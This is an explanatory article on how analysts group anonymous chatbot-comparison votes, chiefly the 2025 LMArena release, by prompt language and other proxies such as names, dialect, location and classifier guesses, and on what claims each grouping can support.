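# Using prompt language as a proxy for user group in preference data without demographic labels

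## What preference votes record, and what they leave out

Preference data record which of two or more AI answers to a prompt a person preferred. Developers train language models on these records, and public websites use them to rank models. Some of the largest public collections include the full conversation and the person's choice but no information about the person, such as age, country or ethnicity. An analyst who wants to know whether different kinds of people prefer different models therefore has to group the votes by something the collection does contain. Several research teams have used the language of the prompt as a proxy, an observed feature that stands in for one missing from the data. They put all votes on Polish prompts in one group and all votes on Russian prompts in another, and treat each group as a population of users.

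The conclusions that prompt language can support as a proxy for user group depend first on what a vote is and how a site collects it.

### How a comparison site collects votes

The best-known comparison site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor votes for the better answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad" if they cannot choose. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

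*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that it compares answers in pairs because thousands of strangers will not share a grading scale, but each of them can say which of two answers is better. The site sets no questions of its own, so voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. This makes the prompts realistic, but it also means that two groups of voters almost never judge the same prompts.

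Arena invites visitors in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like, but only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the rankings. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each.

### The LMArena release of 2025

LMArena (2025) published a collection of votes from its text arena that runs from 17 April to late July 2025. Its name promises 140,000 votes; Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, count 135,634, on 53 models. As late as September 2026, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still called it the latest public release. The models in it are those of mid-2025, so its verdicts on particular models are out of date. Its structure is what matters here. Each row is one vote, with these main fields:

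| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Models | The names of model A and model B |
| Winner | Model A, model B, tie, or both bad |
| Conversation | The prompt and both answers, plus any earlier turns |
| Session identifier and vote order | Which conversation the vote belongs to, and whether it was the first, second or later vote in it |
| Language label | The detected language, with 126 different labels in all |
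| Task tags | Mathematics, creative writing, hard prompts, instruction following, code |
| Format counts | Length in tokens and amount of Markdown formatting |
| Timestamp | When the visitor voted |

There is no voter identifier and no demographic field.

Jung and colleagues report that model A won 35.8% of the votes and model B 36.7%, so more than a quarter of the votes had no winner. A language model, not the voters, assigns the task tags. When LMArena switched to a stricter tagging model, the share of prompts tagged as instruction following fell sharply, mostly because of the switch.

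The session identifier is the closest thing in the release to a voter identifier. LMArena assumes that all votes in one session generally come from one user pursuing one topic, but the identifier can't be used to link that user's separate conversations. It does show that many votes are not independent. Since a redesign in May 2025, a visitor can continue after voting, and the site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. Only about 70% of votes are the first in their session, and the longest session that LMArena found had 118 votes. Including the later votes lowers the scores of all the Gemini models and raises that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For its own statistics on languages and topics under the new design, LMArena keeps only the first vote of each session. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) instead treats every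 vote as a separate user for simplicity, which may count one visitor as several users.

### From votes to a ranking

Suppose 100 votes compare models A and B: 50 for A, 30 for B and 20 ties. The *win rate* of A is the share of comparisons in which voters preferred it. The *win margin* is the share of votes for A minus the share for B, and runs from −1 to 1. Each can be computed from the other:

$$\text{win rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{win margin}$$

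The margin and win rate depend on how ties are counted. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the margin only from votes with a winner, which gives A a margin of 20/80 = 0.25 and a win rate of 62.5%. Moondra and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, which gives a margin of 0.20 and a win rate of 60%. The gap is small here, but it grows with the share of ties, and two groups that press "tie" at different rates can look more or less alike depending on the rule.

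With 53 models there are 1,378 possible pairs, and many of them rarely meet. Comparison sites therefore fit a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model a single score and derives every win probability from differences between scores. If $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the scores of A and B, then

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

Suppose three models have scores of 1.79 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C. The difference between A and B is 0.69, so A beats B 67% of the time, which is odds of 2 to 1. B beats C 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. The odds multiply along a chain of models, so A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these odds, so LMArena can fix one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points and express all other scores relative to it.

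The multiplication makes the model useful because it yields a prediction for A against C even if no voter has compared the two. It is also a strong assumption. If voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences, and the fitted scores are a compromise.

Chiang and colleagues more often draw the pairs of models on which another vote would reduce uncertainty most. To undo the effect on the scores, they give less weight to votes on pairs that are drawn often. These weights do not correct for who voted, so in a *pooled ranking*, which is fitted to all votes together, a group's influence depends on how many votes it casts.

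### How pooling hides a disagreement

Khalaf and colleagues construct an example with three models and two groups of voters. Voters who write in English prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6 (an 80% win rate). Voters who write in Spanish agree on the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin. The table gives the win rates in each group and in a pool with equal numbers of votes from both. The last column gives the win rates from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that pool, with the same number of votes on each pair.

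| Pair | English | Spanish | Pooled votes | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 over 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 1 over 3 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 70% |

In the pooled votes, models 1 and 3 look evenly matched, although each group has a large majority for one of them. Because both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, a single scale fitted to the votes has to put model 1 at the top and model 3 at the bottom. It predicts that model 1 beats model 3 70% of the time, but the true figure among Spanish-language voters is 20%. The ranking also understates how strongly both groups prefer 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The leaderboard would show three models in a moderately clear order, with no sign that the groups disagree about models 1 and 3.

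Moondra and colleagues argue that this is roughly what has happened to the real LMArena ranking, and that its apparent noise is a mixture of coherent language groups with conflicting preferences. But an even split can arise when half the voters always prefer one model and half always prefer the other, or when every voter picks at random. Telling these apart requires repeated votes from identifiable people, and Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that without voter identities they cannot separate differences between users from noise within one user.

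Some voters pick at random. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts in the release that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two answers to a greeting often hardly differ, yet voters still chose a winner for 79% of these prompts.

### Why the demographic labels are missing

A site loses some visitors with every question it asks them. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this trade-off in *compar:IA*, which describes the French government's comparison site. The site had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors need no account and can start as soon as they tick a box consenting to the reuse of the data. The team accepts knowing less about voters in order to make it easier for non-experts to take part.

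Privacy law pushes in the same direction. The French site collects no names or email addresses, only short-term session identifiers, and before publication it discards every conversation in which an automatic filter detects personal data, about 5% of the total. Termignon and colleagues note that this reduces the risk that someone could re-identify a voter and makes it simpler to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. (Language would be of little help as a proxy on this site: 89% of its data is in French.)

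LMArena's case is less clear, because the company may hold labels that it did not release. The version of LMArena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect in September 2025, about six weeks after the last of these votes, lists age, country of residence, IP address and language settings among the data the company may collect. Chiang and colleagues were already using IP addresses in 2024 to detect voters who behaved abnormally. In its December *Privacy Policy* (2025), however, Arena asks users in Europe not to supply information about their ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions. The company may well be able to tell, at least roughly, which country many of its votes come from, but it probably has no systematic record of ethnicity. Outsiders get neither country nor ethnicity, because the company removes identifying details from the data it publishes.

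Khalaf and colleagues ran into this gap in February 2026 while developing robust lotteries, a way of choosing a mixture of models that performs well even for the group it suits least. To test the method, they needed votes they could divide by group. One of their datasets, HUMAINE, includes details about its annotators, so they grouped those people by ethnicity. The LMArena votes were anonymous and had no demographic data, which left prompt language as "the only available group identifier". They kept the four most frequent languages: English, Polish, Russian and Chinese.

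Prompt language can fairly be called a proxy for user group if "group" means a group of people, since language has a plausible link to where someone lives or grew up. Task tags sort prompts by subject, and a session is a single conversation. But language is also a property of the prompt. Someone who asks about a recipe in Polish and about a software bug in English contributes to two language groups, and nothing in the release would show that both votes came from the same person. The label identifies a set of votes, and an analyst has to establish separately whether that set matches any set of people.

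### Different preferences and worse service

Analysts ask two questions about these groups, and the answers can differ. The first is whether the groups prefer different models. Real differences in preference, as opposed to random variation in votes, are called *heterogeneity*. The starkest form is a *preference reversal*, in which two groups prefer opposite models of the same pair. The second question is whether a model, or a choice of models, serves some group worse than the rest, which is called a *disparity*. Khalaf and colleagues measure heterogeneity by how often two randomly drawn groups disagree about which model of a pair is better. They measure service separately, using the *worst-group win rate*, the lowest win rate that a model or mixture achieves in any group.

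Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of one group's votes but only 30% of another's, so the two groups' preferences are reversed. Whether this reversal leads to a disparity depends on which model each group gets. If everyone gets A, it has a win rate of 70% in one group and 30% in the other. If each group gets its favourite, both have a model with a 70% win rate, and the disparity disappears without any change in preferences. A disparity can also occur without a reversal. If A beats B in 90% of one group's votes and 55% of another's, A is the better choice for both groups but a much clearer improvement for the first.

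Some disparities don't appear in win rates, because a win rate only compares models with each other. If models A and B both write fluent English and clumsy Polish, A may beat B by the same margin in both languages even though Polish speakers get much worse answers. In the LMArena release, only "both bad" votes give any information about absolute quality. Moondra and colleagues exclude those votes, and the margin that Khalaf and colleagues define does not account for them. An analyst could compare how often "both bad" occurs in each language, though a high rate might also mean that the group asks harder questions or is quicker to complain.

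## Choosing the feature that defines the groups

An analyst has to decide what the analysis should claim before choosing how to divide the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of the votes on Polish prompts but only 45% on English prompts. An analyst could draw at least three conclusions from the Polish figure, and each requires more assumptions than the one before.

### Three claims

The *service claim* is that A usually gives the better answer when someone sends these models a request in Polish. The *writer claim* is that people who write in Polish prefer A. The *demographic claim* is about a nationality, ethnic group, age group or culture, for example that Poles prefer A whatever language they write in.

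The service claim requires that the language labels be mostly right, that voters can tell a better answer from a worse one, and that the Polish prompts in the sample resemble the Polish requests the analyst cares about. It doesn't depend on who wrote the prompts. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) keeps to this kind of claim. It looks for system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that work well however a user words a question. Its groups differ in language, in signs of how much the writer knows about the subject, and in how the writer frames the question, so they depend on "how the question is phrased, not on inferred user identity". The paper treats language purely as a test of robustness and discusses fairness only for the groups with signs of low health or financial literacy, because people who write that way may be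 less able to fill in missing information on their own.

A claim about the people who write in a language also requires that the votes represent those people. Suppose 10 enthusiasts cast 50 votes each on Polish prompts and 500 other people cast one vote each. If the enthusiasts choose model A over model B 80% of the time and the others do so 40% of the time, A wins 60% of the 1,000 votes. But the average over the 510 people is only 41%, and most of them lean towards B. The LMArena release has no voter identifier, so outsiders can compute the share of votes but not the average per person.

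Even a correct average over voters may not describe other people who write in the language. The French government's comparison site, compar:IA, is part of a national course in digital skills, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. Its French votes may therefore increasingly reflect what students like. The word "prefer" is also ambiguous. If Polish voters choose model A because model B writes clumsy Polish, A does serve them better, but their votes are not evidence that Polish speakers have distinctive tastes.

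The demographic claim adds two more assumptions. The first is that people who write in the language belong to the group, which fails for a Ukrainian in Warsaw who writes in Polish. The second is that members who write in other languages prefer the same models as those who write in this one, which fails for a Pole who uses English at work and prefers different models there.

It is easy to move from a claim about prompts to a claim about their writers without noticing. Khalaf and colleagues call their four LMArena language groups "user subpopulations", a term that describes the writers, though they observe only the language of each prompt. The term is better supported for the ethnic groups in HUMAINE.

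### Prompt language and task

Every vote in the LMArena release has a language label, which is a big practical advantage of grouping by prompt language. There are 126 labels, but not all of them give usable groups. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* keeps the same four languages as Khalaf and colleagues and puts everything else under "Other". It also merges the label for Chinese in general with the one for traditional characters. This merge probably does little harm to a claim about requests in Chinese, but it would matter for a claim about Taiwan.

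The prompt-language label misdescribes the request only when the language detector makes a mistake, but it misclassifies the person whenever they write in a second language or in a language that several countries share. It intrudes little on voters' privacy, since it records only something they revealed by typing.

Unlike a voter's age or address, prompt language is also part of the model's input, so changing it changes both the answers and the people judging them. A gap between language groups can therefore come from the models, the voters or both, and the language label alone isn't enough to tell which.

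Task tags share this property. They also cover the whole release and pose just as little privacy risk, but they describe the subject of a prompt, and people with very different needs bring the same subject to a chatbot. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 comparisons from a platform that records its users' professions. Doctors ask it about clinical treatment, while other people with medical questions ask about fitness and self-diagnosis. Scale Labs reports that software engineers and non-experts prefer different families of models on coding tasks. A "code" tag would put both in one group, and averaging their preferences would hide the disagreement. Task tags are good for supporting claims about tasks and useful to hold constant when comparing languages, but they are a poor proxy for user group.

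### Location and first names

A site's operator can estimate a voter's country from their IP address. The operator can do this for nearly every vote, but outsiders can't do it for any. Location separates voters in Brazil from those in Portugal, and voters in India from those in Nigeria, even when they share a language. It also doesn't normally change the model's answer, so comparing two countries that share a language is cleaner than comparing two languages. Location fails for travellers and for people who route their connection through another country. It also may not match a person's nationality, and it is a weak guide to their ethnicity. An IP address can point to a single household, so an operator that wanted to help researchers would do better to publish only the country.

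First names suggest a person's gender and, less reliably, their ethnicity and age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) uses them to group people, reporting that usage kept rising among those with "typically feminine names". An analyst could group votes the same way if the data contained names.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's models treat a user differently because of the user's name. They call fairness towards the user first-person fairness, to distinguish it from fairness towards third parties, such as job applicants whom a model ranks. They took the opening message of a real ChatGPT conversation, gave it to the model again with a different name stored in the user's profile, and compared the answers. They did this with 1.1 million English prompts and six models, using 30 names for the main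 gender comparison and 320 for comparisons of race and gender. GPT-4o judged the answers.

Chatbots answer the same message differently from one run to the next, so a single pair of answers proves nothing. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model picks each reading half the time whatever the name, then in a quarter of pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering by pure chance. In another quarter it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, $H_R$, from the rate of stereotypes in the expected direction, $H_F$:

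$$H = H_F - H_R$$

In this example $H = 0.25 - 0.25 = 0$, as it should be for a model that ignores names.

On random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. GPT-4o's stereotype ratings correlated strongly with human ratings for gender (0.86) but much less for comparisons of Hispanic-sounding and White-sounding names (0.34), so the gender results are more trustworthy.

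None of this shows what women or men prefer, because no users voted on the responses. A model that ignores names could still suit one gender better, since women and men may raise different subjects and write differently. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such differences. The method also relies on mostly American name statistics. Names are often unavailable too. ChatGPT had access to a name in only about 15% of a user's chats at the time, and the LMArena release has no name field.

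### Dialect and writing style

Groups also differ within a language, and the best evidence concerns social class. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States for *The AI Gap* and collected 6,482 prompts that they had sent to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower class (rungs 1–3), middle class (4–7) and upper class (8–10).

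Lower-class participants wrote longer prompts, averaging 27.0 words against 22.3 for the middle class and 18.4 for the upper class. Their wording was slightly more concrete, scoring 2.66 on a five-point scale against 2.57 for the upper class. They used chatbots less often. Their use was more for brainstorming, general conversation and general knowledge, while middle- and upper-class participants did more writing, coding and data analysis. The groups also approached shared topics differently. When writing prompts about money, lower-class participants asked how to save it and upper-class participants asked how to invest it.

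The paper's abstract also associates lower status with greetings and thanks, but such phrases appeared in 6.3% of lower-class prompts and 4.3% of upper-class ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference in jargon was not significant either.

These patterns hold on average but are of little use for sorting individual prompts. Bassignana and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's class from the words in a prompt. They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of each class that it finds. Its average F1 over the three classes was 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. An analyst who divided votes by prompt length or vocabulary would get groups that mix all three classes and also differ in task.

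Grouping by prompt language would put every participant in the survey in the same group, "English", and the votes of those who use chatbots most would dominate it. A comparison between languages can't detect a disagreement between rich and poor speakers of one language.

Dialect looks more promising because some dialects are historically tied to an ethnic group. But many members of the group don't speak the dialect, some outsiders do, and people who speak it may not type it to a chatbot. Style and dialect appear in any prompt that is long enough, so coverage is wide. The privacy problem arises when the analyst infers somebody's race or class from their phrasing.

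### Attributes guessed by a classifier

A language model can take that step on a large scale by guessing a user's demographics from a conversation. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, for whom they also had age, gender and country. They removed messages that a filter flagged as explicit self-description, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, to guess the three attributes from the remaining messages. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, weighted by class size.

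| Attribute | Llama's score | Always guessing the commonest class | Share of each group that Llama identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | India 95%, Brazil 81%, Nigeria 75%, Pakistan 53% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | Men 89%, women 50% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 | 18–24 69%, 45 and over 0% |

Such errors can shrink the measured difference between groups' votes. In this test, 76% of the people Llama labelled as women were women, and 79% of those it labelled as men were men. If women chose model A 60% of the time and men 40%, the people labelled as women would choose it 55% of the time and those labelled as men 44%, so a true gap of 20 points would shrink to 11.

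That calculation assumes that the women whom the model mislabels vote like other women, and they probably don't. Zaman and Garimella found from the model's explanations that it tended to treat technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. It is therefore likely to label a female software engineer as a man. If engineers prefer different models from other people, the measured gap between "women" and "men" will partly reflect differences in subject matter, and could be larger or smaller than the real gap. The researchers say that Portuguese helped the model identify Brazilians, although it identified Indians even more often.

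A classifier would probably do worse on comparison-site votes. The donated histories averaged roughly a thousand messages, and Llama usually settled on the right country and gender within the first 5% of a history. For someone with a thousand messages, that is still 50 messages, while a vote on LMArena often comes with just one prompt. Relying on voters to state their demographics wouldn't help much either. About a third of the messages in the full collection contained personal information, but only about 0.5% disclosed an age and 0.1% a gender.

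The privacy risk is higher than for any other feature here, because the classifier creates a record that the voter never supplied and can't easily correct. Article 9 of the EU's GDPR gives special protection to data revealing ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, but it doesn't list age, gender, country of residence or language.

A site that guessed its European voters' ethnicity would probably need their explicit consent or another of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, that Article 9 also covers data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation. Zaman and Garimella, following the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argue that the GDPR gives people rights over the data a company collects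 from them but almost no protection against what it infers, which now looks too pessimistic for sensitive attributes. Guessing ethnicity would also get around Arena's own request that users in Europe not supply such information.

The legal position of an outsider who uses a public release is less clear, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Zaman and Garimella argue that removing names and other identifiers does not make conversations anonymous. Their experiment supports this only in part, because the legal definition depends on whether someone can identify the person, and guessing that a writer is a Brazilian woman does not reveal which woman she is.

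### Whether different cues agree

If names, dialect and other cues all measured the same thing, researchers could choose whichever was most convenient. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., January 2026) tested whether they do by giving models different cues to the same user's race or gender. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture.

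One study began with 501 requests for advice on health, salaries and the law, and expanded them to about 14,400 by varying details such as the city. Each request called for a yes, a no or a number. The study signalled that the user was Black or White in four ways: a stated identity, a first name, an earlier conversation by a real person from that group, or dialect (African American Vernacular English or standard American English). It then measured how far each cue shifted the average answer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B or GPT-5.2 to each request, compared with the same model's answer without a cue. If two cues work alike, they should shift the same requests in the same direction, and the correlation between their shifts should be close to 1.

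| Cue | Average correlation with other kinds of cue | Black users whom Llama recognised as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 0.84 with first names | 99.4% |
| First name | 0.84 with stated identity | 4.8–11.5% |
| Earlier conversation | About 0.7 | 0.1–1.7% |
| Dialect | About 0.49 | 14.8% |

Different lists of names gave almost identical results (0.99), so the disagreement came from the kind of cue rather than the particular names. The kind of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. Answers to Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while answers to users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 across different kinds. On identical legal questions, GPT-5.2 appeared to give Black users more favourable answers with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

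Tonneau and colleagues found that Llama mostly took users to be White unless the prompt stated otherwise, so several of the cues had little effect on the race it inferred. The cues also changed other features of the prompt, such as its reading level, which affected the answers independently of race. Earlier conversations raised the reading level by four and a half to five school grades, while dialect lowered it by about two thirds of a grade.

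These numbers measure how models respond to cues, not how people vote, but the same problem applies to votes, particularly when the cue is prompt language. Like dialect, the least consistent cue in the test, prompt language both signals who is writing and changes the text that the model answers. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and controlling for whatever else varies with each one. For votes, that would mean checking whether a gap between Polish and English prompts also appears between voters in Poland and voters in Britain. LMArena might be able to run that check, but users of its public release can't.

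### Recording attributes, or asking for them

Some platforms have more information about their voters because the voters have accounts. In September 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, launched a ranking called SEAL Showdown. Its voters are registered contributors who chat with models on Scale's own platform and occasionally compare two answers. Scale AI advertises that it can verify each voter's country, education, profession, language and age.

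For education, at least, "verify" needs some qualification. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the company sorts users by the information in their résumés:

- *High school and below* means no education beyond secondary school.
- *College* means current enrolment in an undergraduate programme.
- *Professional* means a completed college or university programme and a job in a professional field.
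- *Graduate* means a doctoral or research programme, whether finished or under way.
- *Other* covers vocational training, online courses and the like.

These categories mix education with employment. Someone with a bachelor's degree and an office job counts as "professional", but it is unclear where a bachelor's graduate without a professional job belongs. The report adds the professional and graduate groups together and concludes that 56.6% of users hold an advanced or professional degree, which its definitions don't support. Recorded attributes can have errors too, so an analyst should check how a label is defined before relying on it.

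The voters are also an unusual population, with a median age of 31 and only 5.1% in the lowest education category. Recording voters' attributes reveals this and would let an analyst give more weight to underrepresented groups. To protect privacy, Scale analyses only segments with at least 100 users. It publishes conclusions about voters' attributes but does not release the votes behind its ranking, while LMArena's votes are available without the attributes.

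The remaining option is to ask users about themselves. Termignon and colleagues suggest that compar:IA may in future invite voters to give a broad user category or describe their familiarity with AI. The questions would be optional, and the answers would support simple comparisons between groups, not detailed profiles. At present the site can't correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented.

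Many people will skip questions about their demographics, and those who answer may vote differently from those who don't. Some will give false answers, though perhaps not many. In the survey by Bassignana and colleagues, fewer than 2.5% of participants gave a gender, ethnicity or age that conflicted with their profile on the recruitment platform. But the participants were paid, and anonymous visitors may be less careful.

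Even so, asking voters is the best option for a demographic claim. It measures the attribute itself, and voters know what they have disclosed and can refuse. Not everyone has to answer. If one in ten of compar:IA's 250,000 votes came with an answer, analysts would have 25,000 labelled votes on which to test a proxy before applying it to the rest. But asking can't add labels to votes already collected. For the LMArena votes of 2025, outsiders have the text and what they can derive from it, and among those features prompt language is the easiest to check and the least intrusive.

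The table sets each feature against the three claims.

| Feature | Coverage of the LMArena release | Service claim | Writer claim | Demographic claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | Every vote | Supports it directly | Possible if voters resemble other writers and neither model quality nor task mix explains the gap | Weak without outside data on who writes in the language |
| Task | Every vote | Supports claims about tasks; a useful control for language | Useful only as a control | No support |
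| Location from IP address | None; operator only | Not needed | Separates writers of one language by country | Good for country of residence, poor for ethnicity or age |
| First name | None | Not needed | Separates writers by likely gender | Fair for gender, weaker for ethnicity |
| Dialect or writing style | Most votes, if prompts are long enough | Supports claims about requests in that style | Weak | Weak; entangled with task and reading level |
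| Classifier's guess | Every vote in principle | Not needed | Weak | Better for country than for gender or age; errors concentrate in particular groups |
| Account records, such as résumés | None | Not needed | Good for the platform's own users | Good for the recorded attributes, as the platform defines them |
| Voters' own answers | None | Not needed | Good for those who answer | Best available, for those who answer |

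## Building language groups and finding out who is in them

To build language groups, the analyst uses software to guess the language of each prompt, then chooses which languages to keep, which to merge and how many votes a group needs. These choices determine which votes the analyst compares, but who cast those votes depends on which language people choose when they write to a chatbot.

### Detecting the language

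A language detector compares the letters and words of a text with patterns from text in known languages and returns the closest match. The best detectors are accurate on clean text. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) used GlotLID, which covers 1,665 languages and has an average F1 score above 0.9 on multilingual benchmarks. But many prompts are very different from clean text.

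Short prompts give a language detector little evidence. The word "problem", for example, is correct in English, Polish and Swedish. Closely related languages are hard to tell apart even with more text. The data that Moondra and colleagues analysed have separate labels for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, but many whole sentences are correct in all three.

Other prompts contain more than one language. In *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier*, Prather, Leinonen and colleagues (2024) asked programming students to write prompts in their native language, then sorted the prompts by hand. Of the 92 prompts written by Chinese-speaking postgraduates in New Zealand, only 40 were in Chinese apart from programming terms, while 26 were in English apart from a word or short phrase, 22 were mixed and 4 were pure code. The researchers had asked for Chinese and removed students who used only English,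 so students choosing freely would probably have used even more English. In Portugal and Saudi Arabia, where the students' courses were in their own language, at least 97% of prompts were in that language. A detector that returns one label has to assign each mixed prompt to a single language. When Khalaf and colleagues grouped votes from Search Arena, LMArena's comparison of models that search the web, they dropped rows whose group was missing or not unique. This avoids wrong labels, but dropping mixed prompts would also remove some of the most bilingual voters.

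Code causes a more lopsided error. A Polish programmer may paste 200 lines of Python and add one Polish sentence asking why it crashes. Most of the words are English keywords and variable names, so the detector may well label the prompt as English. Such mistakes move coding prompts from the Polish group to the English one, which makes Polish speakers look less interested in code than they are.

When a prompt asks for a translation, a label that correctly identifies the language of the text can still put the user in the wrong language group. Someone who pastes a Polish letter and types "translate this" probably does not read Polish. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, sorted conversations into detailed tasks, and translation was the most common, at 9.1%.

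Analysts should be most suspicious of labels for rare languages. The 116 languages in Moondra and colleagues' analysis include Klingon, Volapük and Latin. Latin has no native speakers, but it cleared their minimum of 50 votes and got its own ranking. Some of its voters were presumably students doing homework, and others may have written in another language that the detector mislabeled as Latin. Suppose a release has 50,000 English prompts and the detector gives 0.1% of them the same wrong label. This creates a group of 50 votes for a language that nobody used. An analyst should therefore read a sample of the prompts under every small label before treating it as a group.

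### From 136,000 votes to 37,109

Khalaf and colleagues limited the LMArena release to four languages. They also kept only 23 of its 53 models, so that each pair of models would have enough votes. These two filters left 37,109 votes, or 27% of the release.

| Language | Votes | Share of the four groups | Average votes per pair of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 70.5% | 103 |
| Polish | 4,842 | 13.0% | 19 |
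| Russian | 3,530 | 9.5% | 14 |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 6.9% | 10 |

The two cuts overlap, because both remove a vote on a Spanish prompt between two rarely seen models. But we can still say what kind of vote each cut removes.

Dropping 30 models leaves 253 of the 1,378 possible pairs, or 18%. If the votes had been spread evenly over the pairs, about 25,000 would have remained across all languages. Khalaf and colleagues have 37,109 in four languages alone, so the models they kept had been compared with each other far more often than average. Models that joined the site late had less time to collect votes. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, is not among the 23 that remain, although it is third in Moondra and colleagues' pooled ranking. Kimi K2, MiniMax M1 and Tencent's Hunyuan, all from Chinese companies, are also missing, so the data for the Chinese group can't show whether people who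 write in Chinese particularly like any of them.

Restricting the data to English, Polish, Russian and Chinese removes the other 122 labels, including Spanish, German and Arabic. This leaves groups large enough to study, but "worst-group" now means the worst of those four, so a model's poor performance in Arabic does not lower its worst-group win rate.

Even after both cuts, many pairs of models have few votes within a language. Only five Chinese votes compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with Claude Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues therefore apply Laplace smoothing with a constant of 1, which in its usual form adds one imaginary vote for each model in every pair. If voters preferred A to B by 4 votes to 1, smoothing changes the count to 5 to 2 and lowers A's win rate from 80% to 71%, whereas a count of 40 to 10 becomes 41 to 11 and the win rate falls only to 79%. In a pair with no votes, each model gets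 a win rate of 50%.

Smoothing stops a handful of votes from producing an extreme win rate, but it pulls the small groups towards 50% more strongly than the English group, so equal preferences can look unequal. It also never changes which model is ahead, so a lead of 3 votes to 2 that arose by chance can still be counted as a preference reversal.

### Keeping 116 languages

Moondra and colleagues kept nearly all the data. After excluding "both bad" votes, they had 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties across 52 models. The percentages that Jung and colleagues report for the full release imply about 98,000 votes with a winner, so about 9,000 of those are also missing from Moondra and colleagues' data. The drop from 53 models to 52 and from 126 language labels to 116 may explain the difference.

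They then divided the votes in five ways: by language, language family, task, task and language together, and task and language family together. One vote can fall into several groups. Discarding groups with fewer than 50 votes left 388 groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry ranking.

| | Khalaf and colleagues | Moondra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 | 52 |
| Votes | 37,109 | 108,568, including ties |
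| Languages | 4 | 116 |
| Groups | 4 | 388, many of them overlapping |
| Smallest language group | 2,565 votes | At least 50 votes |
| Main remedy for thin data | Fewer models and languages, plus smoothing | Merging languages into families |

A minimum of 50 votes is very low for ranking 52 models. Linking them all through comparisons takes votes on at least 51 different pairs, so a group with exactly 50 votes can't do it. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example from Italian creative-writing prompts. Voters preferred an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon Nova model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The Bradley-Terry model still ranked all four. If no chain of votes through other models connects the two pairs, that ranking is partly arbitrary, because adding 100 points to the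 scores of both o3 and Nova would fit the votes equally well.

Languages with too few votes for a ranking of their own can be merged into families, and Moondra and colleagues found that the family rankings were often useful for these languages. Merging also keeps some language-detection errors from affecting the groups, since a Croatian prompt mislabeled as Serbian still ends up in the Slavic group.

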